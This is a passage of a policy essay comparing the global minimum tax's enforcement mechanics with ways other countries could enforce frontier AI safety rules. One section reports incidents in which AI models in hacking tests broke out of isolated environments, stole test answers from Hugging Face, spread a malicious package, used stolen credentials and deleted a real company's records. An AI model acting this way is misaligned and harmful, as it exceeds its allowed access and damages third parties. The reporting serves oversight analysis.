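The rule may not raise much money later either. American groups no longer have to pay it, and it collects nothing when H or P has already taken the full €10 million. Even with low revenue, the rule could be working as a backstop, since governments may have adopted the other two rules partly to keep the money from going abroad. But tax authorities have not yet shown that they can calculate, divide and collect such a charge across several countries, and the courts have not yet decided whether this is legal.

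## Using other countries' laws to enforce AI safety requirements

If country H leaves €10 million of tax uncollected, other countries can collect exactly that amount. But if H lets a frontier developer skip €200 million of safety work, country A cannot do that work instead. The work might include sealing off the computers on which the developer tests models, guarding its files against theft and training its models to refuse dangerous requests. It happens inside the company, mostly before A's officials have anything to inspect.

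Country A could make up for a little of the neglect by testing a model before anyone sells it there and blocking it if it fails. But only the developer could fix the problem, and people elsewhere could use the model in the meantime. Foreign governments can therefore do little more than make neglect expensive, in the hope that the developer or its government decides that the safety work is cheaper. The tax backstop succeeds even if nobody changes their behaviour, because governments still receive the money, whereas a penalty for neglecting safety achieves almost nothing unless somebody responds to it.

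Governments could impose that cost through conditions on sales, limits on chip exports, duties on cloud providers or a charge on careless developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for combining such measures. No published work seems to compare this plan with Pillar Two, so any comparison has to rest on how the two schemes work.

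### Conditions on sales

The EU's AI Act, which also covers foreign developers, is the main example of a market-access condition for frontier AI. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so a developer that sells little in Europe can still face a large penalty.

Suppose the developer in H has a turnover of €20 billion, of which €3 billion comes from the EU. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the developer saves €200 million by skipping the safety work, complying makes financial sense only if the chance of the full fine is above one in three. Losing the European market is a much stronger threat, because it would cost the developer €3 billion of sales a year. A top-up tax doesn't depend on chance in this way, since the group calculates and pays what it owes every year.

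The EU is still at an early stage of using these powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal questions to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies.

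A country that bans a model also denies it to its own people and businesses. They lose more as models become more useful, so a developer may doubt that a government would go through with a ban. The EU's threat is more believable than a small country's because a developer loses far more by leaving a large market. Sales conditions work best against a company that earns a lot in the country imposing them, and worst against one that gives its models away or uses them only internally.

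### Chips and the machines that make them

A developer can train a frontier model without foreign customers, but it needs thousands of advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A few governments can therefore cut off most of the supply.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the limits several times. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. These controls serve national security and do not depend on whether the buyer's country has AI safety requirements. Export controls meant to enforce AI safety would deny chips to any country that had not adopted the common rules, and would be lifted once it did.

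Trager and colleagues point to export agreements on missile technology and on nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Members tell one another which sales they consider dangerous, and some follow a "no undercut" policy so that a buyer refused by one country cannot go to another. Their lists include some fairly ordinary items, such as general chemistry equipment, so the method is not limited to products with only one use.

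Unlike sales conditions, chip controls reach developers that sell nothing abroad. But they work slowly because a developer keeps the chips it already has, so a ban today mostly affects the models it would train in a year or more. The developer can also buy chips from smugglers or rent computing power in a third country. Better training methods weaken the controls further, since a developer needs fewer chips to train an equally capable model.

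Export controls on chips cost the exporting country sales and give the holdout a reason to build its own chip industry. Once it has one, the threat no longer works. The controls also hurt universities and hospitals in the holdout that had nothing to do with its safety policy. And they do little about careless developers in the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply American companies, but both rely on American military support.

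### Duties on cloud providers

Many developers rent their computing power from cloud providers, the companies that own large data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these providers as intermediaries, as they already use airlines. Airlines have to keep records of their passengers, check their identities and refuse to board some of them. A cloud provider could similarly record how much computing each customer uses, verify the customer's identity and cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

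Providers already hold much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. Heim and colleagues think this would probably let them distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model and measure how much computing it took. To tell whether a developer ran a particular safety test, providers would currently have to look at its code and data. They could therefore tell a regulator that a developer in H is training a very large model, and stop the training if the regulator asked, but someone else would have to judge whether the developer was being careful.

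Like the income inclusion rule, this approach can reach across borders. If a cloud company based in country A owns a data centre in country H, A can require the company to apply A's rules there, just as a parent company's country can tax the subsidiary's profit. The United States took a first step in 2023, when President Biden's executive order called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

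Heim and colleagues warn that developers will move to providers in countries with looser rules unless many governments impose the same duties. Providers may also lose foreign customers, especially governments, that don't want a supplier reporting on them to Washington or Brussels. The arrangement is weaker for the largest developers, some of which own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company uses internally, but the company would then be reporting on itself.

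### A charge on careless developers

The closest equivalent to a top-up tax would be a charge equal to what a developer saved by neglecting safety, which is €200 million in the example. A and B could split the charge in proportion to the developer's sales in each country, because a developer may have customers where it has no staff or property. If A accounts for 60% of those sales, it collects €120 million and B collects €80 million. If B repeals its law, A collects all €200 million.

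This works as a tax because the developer no longer gains anything from neglecting the safety work, but it fails as a safety measure if the developer pays and changes nothing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists this problem among the reasons against AI taxes, noting that companies may treat a tax as a fee. The charge would have to be larger than the saving, perhaps twice as large, and end once the developer did the work. Even then, a developer racing its competitors might choose to pay €400 million to release a model three months earlier.

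Economists usually want such a charge to equal the expected harm. Suppose a disaster would cost €1 trillion. If the neglect raises the probability of that disaster by 1 in 10,000, the right charge is €100 million, and if it raises it by 1 in 1,000, the right charge is €1 billion. Nobody can currently say which figure is closer. A charge based on the cost of the skipped work avoids this problem, but officials still have to find out what the developer skipped and what it would have cost.

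Faivre and Cen agree that developers do not pay for the catastrophic risks they create, and that many AI harms are hard to measure. They suggest that when an activity is itself dangerous and its harm is irreversible, governments should tax it near its source instead of taxing the eventual users. This is difficult for a foreign government such as A's, because the source is in H, and A usually has access only to the sales.

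*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a "token tax" on those sales to offset AI's effects on jobs and government revenue, not to improve safety. If a customer's usage costs $1 and the tax is 10%, the developer owes $0.10 to the country where the customer is. The developer would still owe the tax if it moved the model to a data centre in a tax haven, because the tax depends on where people use the model. Cloud providers would check the developer's figures against their own records. A country could use the same system to charge only developers that fall short on safety, which would make their products more expensive than those of careful competitors.

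Under a charge, the model stays on sale in A, so A's businesses lose less than they would under a ban. The charge also raises money, which Faivre and Cen would like governments to spend partly on oversight. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received at most $10 million for 2026, so even a small charge on a large developer could pay for a lot of testing. But a charge that falls mostly on American companies would invite retaliation, as digital taxes did. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries would be harder to intimidate than one acting alone.

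### A plan to certify countries

Trager and colleagues propose penalizing countries instead of individual companies. A group of governments would create an International AI Organization to write minimum standards for civilian AI, which would exclude systems that states build for their armies and intelligence agencies. The organisation would certify a country if its laws met the standards and its officials could reliably enforce them.

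National regulators would continue to supervise developers, and the international body would inspect the regulators. This is partly to protect secrets, because an international inspector inside a frontier developer could learn how to build its models. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the international body to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself.

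The paper sketches one set of standards that would require countries to license any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's current threshold. Countries would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and companies that train large models. A data centre could lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer.

Certified countries would then ban imports of products made with an uncertified country's AI, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. If H were uncertified, its developer could not sell its model in A. A carmaker in a certified country also could not sell cars in A that its engineers had designed using that model.

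The idea comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the American aviation authority can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that oversight falls short. China and the EU have related policies. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that neglect international shipping rules.

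Trager and colleagues cite the record of these schemes as evidence that theirs is feasible. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft also improved enormously in that time, so the audits explain only part of the decline. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's rules against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, under the threat of being blacklisted. They concede that nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented. The figures suggest that access to markets can get governments to change their laws, which is the harder part of the plan, but they are weaker evidence that the new laws make people safer.

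*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) emphasises the advantage that the organisation would not need a treaty. Under its "basic" form of enforcement, each participating country decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. Under the "strong" form, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. A shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), leans towards the strong form, since it makes the import ban one of the standards and leaves only the export ban optional.

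### Certification and the undertaxed profits rule

Both schemes let countries act against a holdout that has agreed to nothing, but they put pressure on it differently.

| | Undertaxed profits rule | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the penalty | A group whose profit is undertaxed | Every company that relies on AI from the uncertified country |
| What triggers it | An effective tax rate below 15% | The lack of a certificate |
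| What the enforcing country gains | A share of the missing tax | No revenue, and it loses some imports and exports |
| What link it needs to the company | Staff or property on its territory | Sales there, or a need for its chips |
| If one enforcing country leaves | The others collect its share | The holdout recovers part of its market |
| Whether members must enforce | No | Only in the strong form |

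The most important difference is probably what happens when a country drops out. Suppose the developer in H sells €4 billion a year in A, €2 billion in B and €4 billion in countries that ignore the scheme. If A and B both ban its models, it loses €6 billion in annual sales. If B drops out, it loses only €4 billion, and H is under less pressure to change its law. If B drops out of the tax rule, A collects the whole €10 million and the group's tax bill stays the same.

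The two systems also give enforcing countries opposite incentives. A loses revenue if it repeals the undertaxed profits rule, but if it lifts an import ban, its businesses regain a useful product. Each country would therefore prefer to leave enforcement of the ban to the others. The strong form is meant to solve this by taking away the certificate of any country that stops enforcing the ban, which would then face the same restrictions as H. Pillar Two has no such penalty and does not need one, because countries gain revenue by enforcing it.

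The strong form is harder to start because governments must commit to restricting trade with countries they may depend on. It may also be brittle, because losing certification is a serious threat only while the certified countries together make up a large market. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, others might follow, and the scheme could fall back to its basic form or collapse.

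Certification also treats all of a country's developers alike. A careful developer in H loses its foreign customers because H's government refuses to legislate, while a careless one gains nothing by improving. The careful developer can lobby its government or move, and certification is partly meant to create that pressure. A fairer version would let foreign inspectors approve individual developers in uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues consider monitoring individual companies abroad as an optional extra, but expect it to be controversial and think it could make certification less attractive to governments.

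### What stands in the way

American participation is again the main difficulty. If the United States declined to be certified, A would have to give up American models and every product developed with them. By 2026 that could include a large share of the world's software. Governments found it too harmful to their own interests to keep applying the undertaxed profits rule to American groups, and this ban would harm them much more. Irwin and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their token tax, that the United States and China could use their control of the AI supply chain to undermine it.

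Trager and colleagues themselves identify further problems. Countries would need new ways to control software, because customs officers cannot stop a model sent as data the way they can stop a crate of chips. Governments may also try to use the organisation to spy on rivals' developers. The great powers' interests in AI diverge, whereas they share an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons away from other countries.

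The standards could reveal secrets too. If a developer found a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, regulators should lower their thresholds, but explaining why would tell competitors that such a method exists. The paper suggests borrowing the precautions that nuclear inspectors use for secret intelligence, but acknowledges that these would not fully solve the problem.

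A group of countries could avoid some of these difficulties by starting with a ban on only the models themselves, not every product made with them. This would be easier to enforce and would disrupt less trade. It would also put less pressure on H.

### Trade law

World Trade Organization rules generally stop governments from discriminating between foreign suppliers, but they allow measures needed to protect life or health, or to defend a country's essential security. Trager and colleagues think their import and export limits would fit these exceptions, although they note that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

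WTO judges decide whether a trade restriction is necessary by considering how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how severely it limits trade and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues consider preventing AI disasters an important enough purpose. They think the trade restrictions would probably pass as long as they reduce the risk and follow agreed international standards.

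The answer probably depends on the product. Banning a model that failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons plainly protects people in A. Banning a car because its designers used a model from H is a broader and more powerful threat, but it is harder to defend because it does very little for anyone's safety in A, apart from the pressure it puts on H. Fining H's developer would be a milder alternative.

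Exemptions would create another weakness. If A banned uncertified Indian models but allowed uncertified American ones because it feared retaliation, India could argue that the discrimination was arbitrary. A might win by invoking the security exception, which covers action a government itself "considers necessary". If A lost, it may still be able to stall the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019. Trade law is therefore more likely to give other countries a respectable reason to retaliate than to stop a determined government.

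### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the model files for anyone to download and run. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, though the gap may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability.

If the gap is about the same for help with biological weapons, an ability that appears in a closed model in January will be in a downloadable model by April. Enforcement takes longer. OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July 2026, and the European Commission was still deciding in December whether to open a formal investigation. If the model had been open, people could have copied it many times before the Commission acted.

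Once people have the files, withdrawing the model from the market achieves little, because the Commission can order a developer to stop offering it but not to delete copies on other people's computers. A developer that sells other services in the EU may still care about a fine. The law can also reach whoever puts a model online, though the threat of liability deters respectable laboratories more than anonymous uploaders. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that even researchers who publish models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face may be liable.

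Chip controls can slow the training of the next open model, but they do much less to limit the use of one that already exists. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Trager and colleagues note, so many more people can run one than train one. Cloud providers could refuse to run a banned model for their customers, which would stop some large-scale misuse. But they couldn't stop a company from running it on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues identify the same gap in their token tax and suggest an international register of advanced chips to help close it.

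Nearly all the useful pressure on developers of open models therefore has to come before publication. A foreign government could threaten to bar all of a developer's products from its market if the developer releases a dangerous model without testing it. This might influence a company with large sales abroad, but it would hardly affect one that earns its money at home or is funded by a government.

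### Harm before a model goes on sale

Several incidents in 2026 caused harm before anyone sold the model responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test computers had no direct internet access, only a connection to a program for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, reached a computer with internet access and took the test answers from Hugging Face's database. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

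Anthropic reported four incidents from its own hacking tests, all in exercises that the same outside partner had built. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

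Testing by governments can go wrong too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. A country that insists on testing foreign models itself would take on some of this risk.

A condition on selling a particular model does not cover these harms. The AI Act exempts research and testing before sale, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads its duty to report serious incidents as tied to market access. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that this leaves a gap for prototypes that never go on sale. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks,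 but lawyers dispute this. It is an open question whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, and *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four arguments that it does.

The other measures would have helped little. Both developers are American, so export controls would not have denied them chips. A cloud provider could have recorded how much computing the tests used, but it probably could not have detected an open connection that should have been closed. A charge based on sales would have collected nothing on the prototype.

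The undertaxed profits rule suggests a better design. It allows A to charge a group's local subsidiary because of profits that another part of the group earned in H. A safety law could similarly apply to the developer rather than to each model. A company could sell any model in A only if it secured its tests and reported serious incidents for all its models, including those it never planned to release. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large businesses in Europe, so they would have a strong reason to comply with such a law there.

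Such a law would also face AmFree's objection to the tax rule, that it penalises a company for what happened elsewhere. The case for the safety law may be stronger, because a model that escapes from a test in California can attack a computer in A within minutes, whereas untaxed profit in H does not harm A in a comparable way. But A would have to learn what happened inside a foreign laboratory, and in both cases much of the public evidence came from the developers.

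Other countries' laws would still not apply to a laboratory that sells nothing abroad. Those countries could try to deny it chips or rented computing power, but if it already had enough computing power of its own, only its home government could make it test safely.

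## Why countries adopted the tax, and what might lead them to adopt AI safety rules

Foreign governments can pressure a careless AI developer, but only its home government can supervise everything it does. Common rules therefore depend on governments choosing to adopt them. The usual explanation for why countries adopted Pillar Two is revenue. The legal scholar Ruth Mason argues that the hope of revenue makes joining almost irresistible, but Wei Cui, another legal scholar, argues that the countries where multinationals are based lose by joining. AI safety rules raise little or no money, so governments would need other reasons to adopt them.

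### Mason's argument that there is no way out

The government of country H has kept its 5% tax rate to attract investment. Once enough other countries have Pillar Two laws, one of them will collect the missing €10 million on the group's €100 million profit, so the group pays €15 million whatever H does. H's low rate no longer gives the group a reason to be in H. H can still decide who gets the €10 million, and it is better off introducing a domestic top-up tax and collecting the money itself.

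Mason (2022), in *A Wrench in GLOBE's Diabolical Machinery*, applies the same reasoning to the parent company's country, P. If neither H nor P acts, countries A and B will share the tax, so P should adopt the income inclusion rule and collect it first. Mason calls this the "no-exit" quality of the rules. Pascal Saint-Amans, then the OECD's departing head of tax, spoke admiringly of their "devilish logic".

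The argument assumes that enough countries adopt the rules that multinationals cannot avoid them all. Mason thinks a fairly small group could be enough at first, because most of the largest multinationals have their parent companies in a handful of high-tax countries. But if those countries had only the income inclusion rule, companies might move their headquarters elsewhere, and the adopting countries would be tempted to drop the rule. The undertaxed profits rule is meant to make such moves pointless.

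The argument also assumes that a low-tax government values the revenue more than whatever its low rate can still attract. Noked (2022), in *The Case for Domestic Minimum Taxes on Multinationals*, expects this of developing countries that offer tax breaks, and of financial centres such as Singapore and Hong Kong, where companies do real business. But if a haven that holds only paper profits starts charging 15%, companies have little reason to stay, and other countries may still tax the same profits under their own rules against tax avoidance.

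### Cui's argument that home countries lose

*Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (Cui, 2024) assumes that in the long run governments try to maximise national income, which includes their companies' profits as well as tax revenue. When P taxes its own group, money moves from shareholders in P to P's government, so P as a whole is no poorer, whereas the money leaves P when H taxes the group.

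The table follows the €100 million of profit in H, assuming that all the group's shareholders live in P.

| What countries do | H collects | P collects | A and B collect | Group keeps | P's national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country has a minimum tax | €5m | 0 | 0 | €95m | €95m |
| P adopts the income inclusion rule, H does nothing | €5m | €10m | 0 | €85m | €95m |
| P adopts the income inclusion rule, H adds a domestic top-up tax | €15m | 0 | 0 | €85m | €85m |
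| A and B use the undertaxed profits rule, H and P do nothing | €5m | 0 | €10m | €85m | €85m |

Cui also assumes that governments anticipate one another's responses. P can see that if it adopts the income inclusion rule, H will introduce a domestic top-up tax and collect the €10 million first. P would be €10 million poorer and gain nothing, so it does better not to adopt the rule. If P has already adopted the rule, it gains by repealing it, and H may then have to drop its own tax to keep the group from leaving. Cui concludes that Pillar Two could unravel even after many countries have adopted it. The published version, Cui (2024), calls the tax "incentive incompatible".

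Germany is an example of how large the loss could be. Cui cites estimates by the economists Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier that Germany could collect €5.1 billion to €6.7 billion a year from the income inclusion rule if no other country responded. If every host country introduced a domestic top-up tax, those countries would collect that money instead. Germany would then collect only €1.7 billion to €1.9 billion more, which would come from its companies shifting less profit out of the country.

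This overstates the loss, since many shareholders of German companies live elsewhere. If half of them do, German residents would bear only half of the foreign tax, or about €2.6 billion to €3.4 billion. Foreigners would also pay half of the additional German tax, from which Germany would gain about €0.9 billion. The country would still lose roughly €1.6 billion to €2.5 billion a year.

Supporters of the tax reply that a minimum rate limits tax competition, which lets countries like Germany raise their own rates. Cui answers that nobody has shown this benefit to be worth tens of billions a year. The minimum is also well below German rates, so German companies still have a reason to shift profit abroad.

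### Whether the backstop changes the calculation

In the last row of the table, P loses €10 million to A and B. Mason would expect P to prevent this by adopting the income inclusion rule. According to Cui, that would not help P, because H would respond with a domestic top-up tax and P would lose the €10 million to H instead.

Cui doubts that the backstop would push H to act, because A can charge only the group's companies in A. Suppose the group invests only where it can earn 10% a year. A €100 million factory in H would earn €9 million a year, so H offers a tax break worth €1 million a year. A then charges the group's subsidiary in A an extra €1 million, which cancels the tax break, and the group does not build the factory. The group would not build it without the tax break either, so H has no reason to introduce a top-up tax. And if the group's business in A also barely earns 10%, the group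 may leave A and keep the tax break.

The threat works when the group would stay in both countries anyway, since H's tax break then achieves nothing and H may as well withdraw it. Cui considers such cases unusual, because a government that knew a company would stay would already have taxed it more.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Cui acknowledges that governments find it hard to limit a tax break to the investments that need it, so many companies probably receive breaks they could do without. A multinational with factories and thousands of staff in Germany or Japan is also unlikely to leave because of a modest extra charge there.

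Cui accepts that the backstop works in one situation, when P taxes its own groups lightly at home and A and B threaten to collect the difference. P can then keep the money by introducing a domestic top-up tax, because no other country has an earlier claim to it.

### Who has adopted the rules

The fullest count comes from Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, who have data for 218 countries and territories:

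| Rule | In force in 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
| Income inclusion rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Undertaxed profits rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

By 2026, 33 jurisdictions had all three of the global minimum tax's rules, 30 had one or two, and 155 had none. Even among members of the Inclusive Framework, more than half had none.

Adoption is concentrated in Europe, where 33 of 50 countries and territories have the income inclusion rule, compared with 9 of 48 in Asia. *G7 France* (Motala, 2026) describes a gap in adoption between rich and poor countries. All G7 members except the United States have all three rules, as do 68% of OECD members, but 65% of countries outside the OECD have taken no meaningful steps. The United States, China and India have none of the rules.

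Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia are also waiting. The EU directive lets countries with few parent companies postpone the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules until 2030, and all five have done so. In December 2025 they asked for six more years because of the administrative burden, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Presses for OECD Deal to Finalize This Week* (2025).

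### How well the two arguments fit

Mason's argument fits the evidence from low-tax countries. Of the 22 tax havens that Koch and colleagues identify, 14 have a domestic top-up tax, though only 5 have the undertaxed profits rule. Across all countries, a corporate tax rate one percentage point lower is associated with a 1.2-percentage-point higher chance of having a domestic top-up tax. This pattern is consistent with low-tax countries wanting to collect tax that other countries would otherwise collect.

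Countries also seem to respond to one another. Koch and colleagues looked at the ten countries that invest most in each country. When the share of those ten with the income inclusion rule was 10 percentage points higher, the country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax. Mason and Cui both predict this. Koch and colleagues found no similar link with the undertaxed profits rule, which favours Cui's view that this backstop does little. But every country with the undertaxed profits rule also has the other two, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and the undertaxed profits rule had applied for little more than a year.

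Cui's argument fits some large countries better. China and India have many multinationals of their own and have not adopted the tax. Hong Kong, which hosts many companies from elsewhere, has both a domestic top-up tax and the income inclusion rule, although mainland China has neither. Mason expected the United States to come under growing pressure to join as other countries adopted the backstop, but it instead obtained an exemption by threatening retaliation.

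Other home countries have behaved less as Cui expected. When Cui wrote in 2024, Australia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had not adopted the income inclusion rule. All but Brazil have since done so, and Brazil has introduced only a domestic top-up tax. Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom have kept the income inclusion rule even though it sends some of their companies' money abroad. Cui concedes that some governments may not have been maximising national income.

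The number of countries with each rule rose again in 2026, so the system has not unravelled. But eight of the eleven additions that year were domestic top-up taxes. Low-tax countries are still joining to collect revenue, while few more countries are starting to tax profits that other countries undertax. If the countries that already do this stopped, low-tax countries would have much less reason to keep their new taxes.

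### What the tax has raised

Ireland is the clearest winner so far. Finance minister Simon Harris expects the 15% rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). The first large payments came this year. Multinationals paid an additional €1 billion in July (The Irish Times, *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July*, 2026), and total corporate tax reached a record €10.8 billion in November. The top-up tax accounts for only part of the November figure, which The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026) also attributes to better-than-expected earnings at technology companies.

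Much smaller havens expect gains too. Guernsey's government included an estimated £39 million from the tax in its 2025 surplus of about £105 million, though officials warned that the final amount could differ, according to Guernsey Press' *States more than £100m in the black for 2025* (2026). Jersey's budget relies on roughly £50 million a year from the tax. A minister told its parliament, the States Assembly (2026), that most groups paying the tax there would stay within its scope despite the exemption for American groups. Bermuda also expects a substantial gain, according to a Financial Times report cited in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). Koch and colleagues count Bermuda among the countries without a Pillar Two rule because it introduced an ordinary 15% corporate tax for large groups instead of a domestic top-up tax.

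These gains support Mason's claim that low-tax countries are better off collecting the money themselves. They also fit Cui's claim that the tax transfers income from home countries to host countries, since American companies pay much of Ireland's corporate tax. Noked's warning that companies would leave havens has not come true in Guernsey, where the head of the treasury told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating. In the same article, John Vella of Oxford University suggested that companies may still be waiting to see how the rules work before they move.

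High tax revenue in a haven does not show that profit shifting has stopped, and may even mean that companies still report a lot of profit there and pay 15% on it. The law professor Andrew Leahey, whom Speck also quotes, would judge the tax by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profit.

### Bargains with reluctant governments

Mason's argument applies once enough countries have joined. Before that, a reluctant government can bargain, because the others need its support. The July 2021 version of the political statement set a minimum rate of "at least 15%", and Ireland declined to sign because the rate might later rise. The October version dropped "at least", and Ireland joined. Ireland could also keep its 12.5% rate for companies too small for Pillar Two.

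Estonia taxes profit only when a company pays it out to shareholders, so a company that reinvests its profit can appear to pay no tax. The October statement exempted profits in such systems from top-up tax if companies paid them out within four years and the country then taxed them at 15% or more. This concession mainly accommodated a different kind of tax system. Hungary, which has a 9% rate, won a ten-year transition with a larger allowance for staff and equipment, which reduced the amount of profit that the minimum covered.

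In 2022 Poland and then Hungary held up the EU directive. Mason points out that neither country was large enough to stop Pillar Two by staying out, but EU law required every member's consent, so each could block the directive for the whole bloc. Both used this veto to demand EU funds that the European Commission was withholding over problems with the rule of law. In September 2022 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain promised to introduce the tax "by any possible means". Mason suggested that they legislate separately or use an EU procedure that lets as few as nine members go ahead together.

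Hungary lifted its veto in December 2022 as part of a wider deal over EU funds. Repealing the directive would also require unanimity, so any member that wants to keep it can block repeal. This may be one reason European countries have not behaved as Cui predicted.

Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join the October 2021 statement. Kenya and Nigeria objected mainly to Pillar One, which would have replaced their digital taxes. Both have since introduced 15% minimum taxes for large multinationals, so they found it worthwhile to collect the money even though they had not endorsed the deal.

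### What could take the place of revenue

No study seems to have tested what would persuade governments to adopt AI safety requirements, so any answer is an inference from the tax and from how developers operate.

In Mason's argument, the company pays whether or not its host country joins, and the host country gains by joining. Conditions on sales can partly reproduce the first of these effects. Suppose A and B require H's frontier developer to do €200 million of safety work before it can sell to their customers, and the developer does it. If H then passes the same requirement, its developer may need to spend only another €10 million on paperwork and extra tests. If H had legislated first, its law would have cost the developer the full €200 million. Early adopters therefore reduce the cost that later adopters' laws impose on their own developers.

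The second half is harder to reproduce. H gives up €10 million if it stays out of the tax, but it loses nothing by staying out of the safety rules and still benefits from the work that A and B made its developer do. To give H a reason to join, A and B need to offer something they can withhold if it does not.

Cui's objection is less of a problem for AI. When P adopts the income inclusion rule, its companies may end up paying a foreign government, whereas a developer that spends more on safety mostly pays its own staff and suppliers, often in the same country, and people there are safer too. Governments worry more about delay than about this spending. If a safety requirement delayed a model by three months while a foreign competitor released its own, the developer could lose far more than €200 million.

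### Countries with frontier developers

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. For these two governments, control over their own companies may be the closest equivalent to revenue as a reason to adopt safety rules. Noked notes that the European Commission cited control as a reason for domestic top-up taxes, arguing that they would preserve members' sovereignty by letting each country tax the companies on its own territory. The British government also expected such a tax to simplify compliance for companies.

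The same reasons could apply to AI. If A and B insist on inspecting H's developer, H may prefer to have its own officials inspect it and send only the conclusions abroad, which would protect the developer's secrets. The developer may prefer this too. If five foreign regulators each wanted a separate audit that took its engineers a month, a single audit at home could save it four months of their work.

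H gains this control only if A and B promise to accept its findings, because if they inspected the developer anyway, H's law would just add another inspector. The promise has to depend on H's regulator doing the job properly. Otherwise H could pass a weak law and still get the benefit.

To protect its developers, the United States could pass a federal law and ask the EU to rely on American regulators. It could instead use threats, as it did in tax, and threaten tariffs unless the EU's AI Office stops questioning American developers. Threats are faster and do not need Congress. Control over who regulates its developers is probably a better inducement for a middle-sized country that cannot make such threats and has a developer that sells mostly abroad.

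Market access has the same weakness, since it matters less to a government whose developers have a huge market at home. China would value access to advanced chips more. The United States could in theory relax its export controls in return for binding safety requirements, but the controls exist to limit China's military and technological power, so relaxing them would defeat their purpose. More chips would also help Chinese developers train more capable models, which could increase the danger the requirements were meant to reduce. The exchange would make sense only if the United States trusted both the requirements and the inspections.

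Exchanging testing methods would be easier. Chinese guidance and the EU's rules already cover loss of control. Governments could share ways to test whether a model evades monitoring, and this would not require revealing how to build one. Sharing tests would not persuade a government that thinks the risk is small, but it would make it easier for a government that already wants a safety law to adopt one.

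The 2021 bargains also suggest what these governments might ask for. Ireland wanted assurance that the minimum rate would not rise. A government with a frontier developer will probably want similar assurance about safety rules, but a fixed standard could be out of date within a year. Other governments could instead promise notice of any change and a vote on it, without giving anyone a veto. A concession like Estonia's, which allows a different system to reach the same result, would do less damage than one like Hungary's ten-year transition, which would be far too long for frontier AI.

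### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a safety law would not slow down a domestic company, but it would not help keep one under domestic control either. A small country's law is unlikely to change how a foreign developer behaves, and the developer might delay releasing its models there to avoid having to comply. Such a country can reasonably leave regulating frontier developers to the EU and California.

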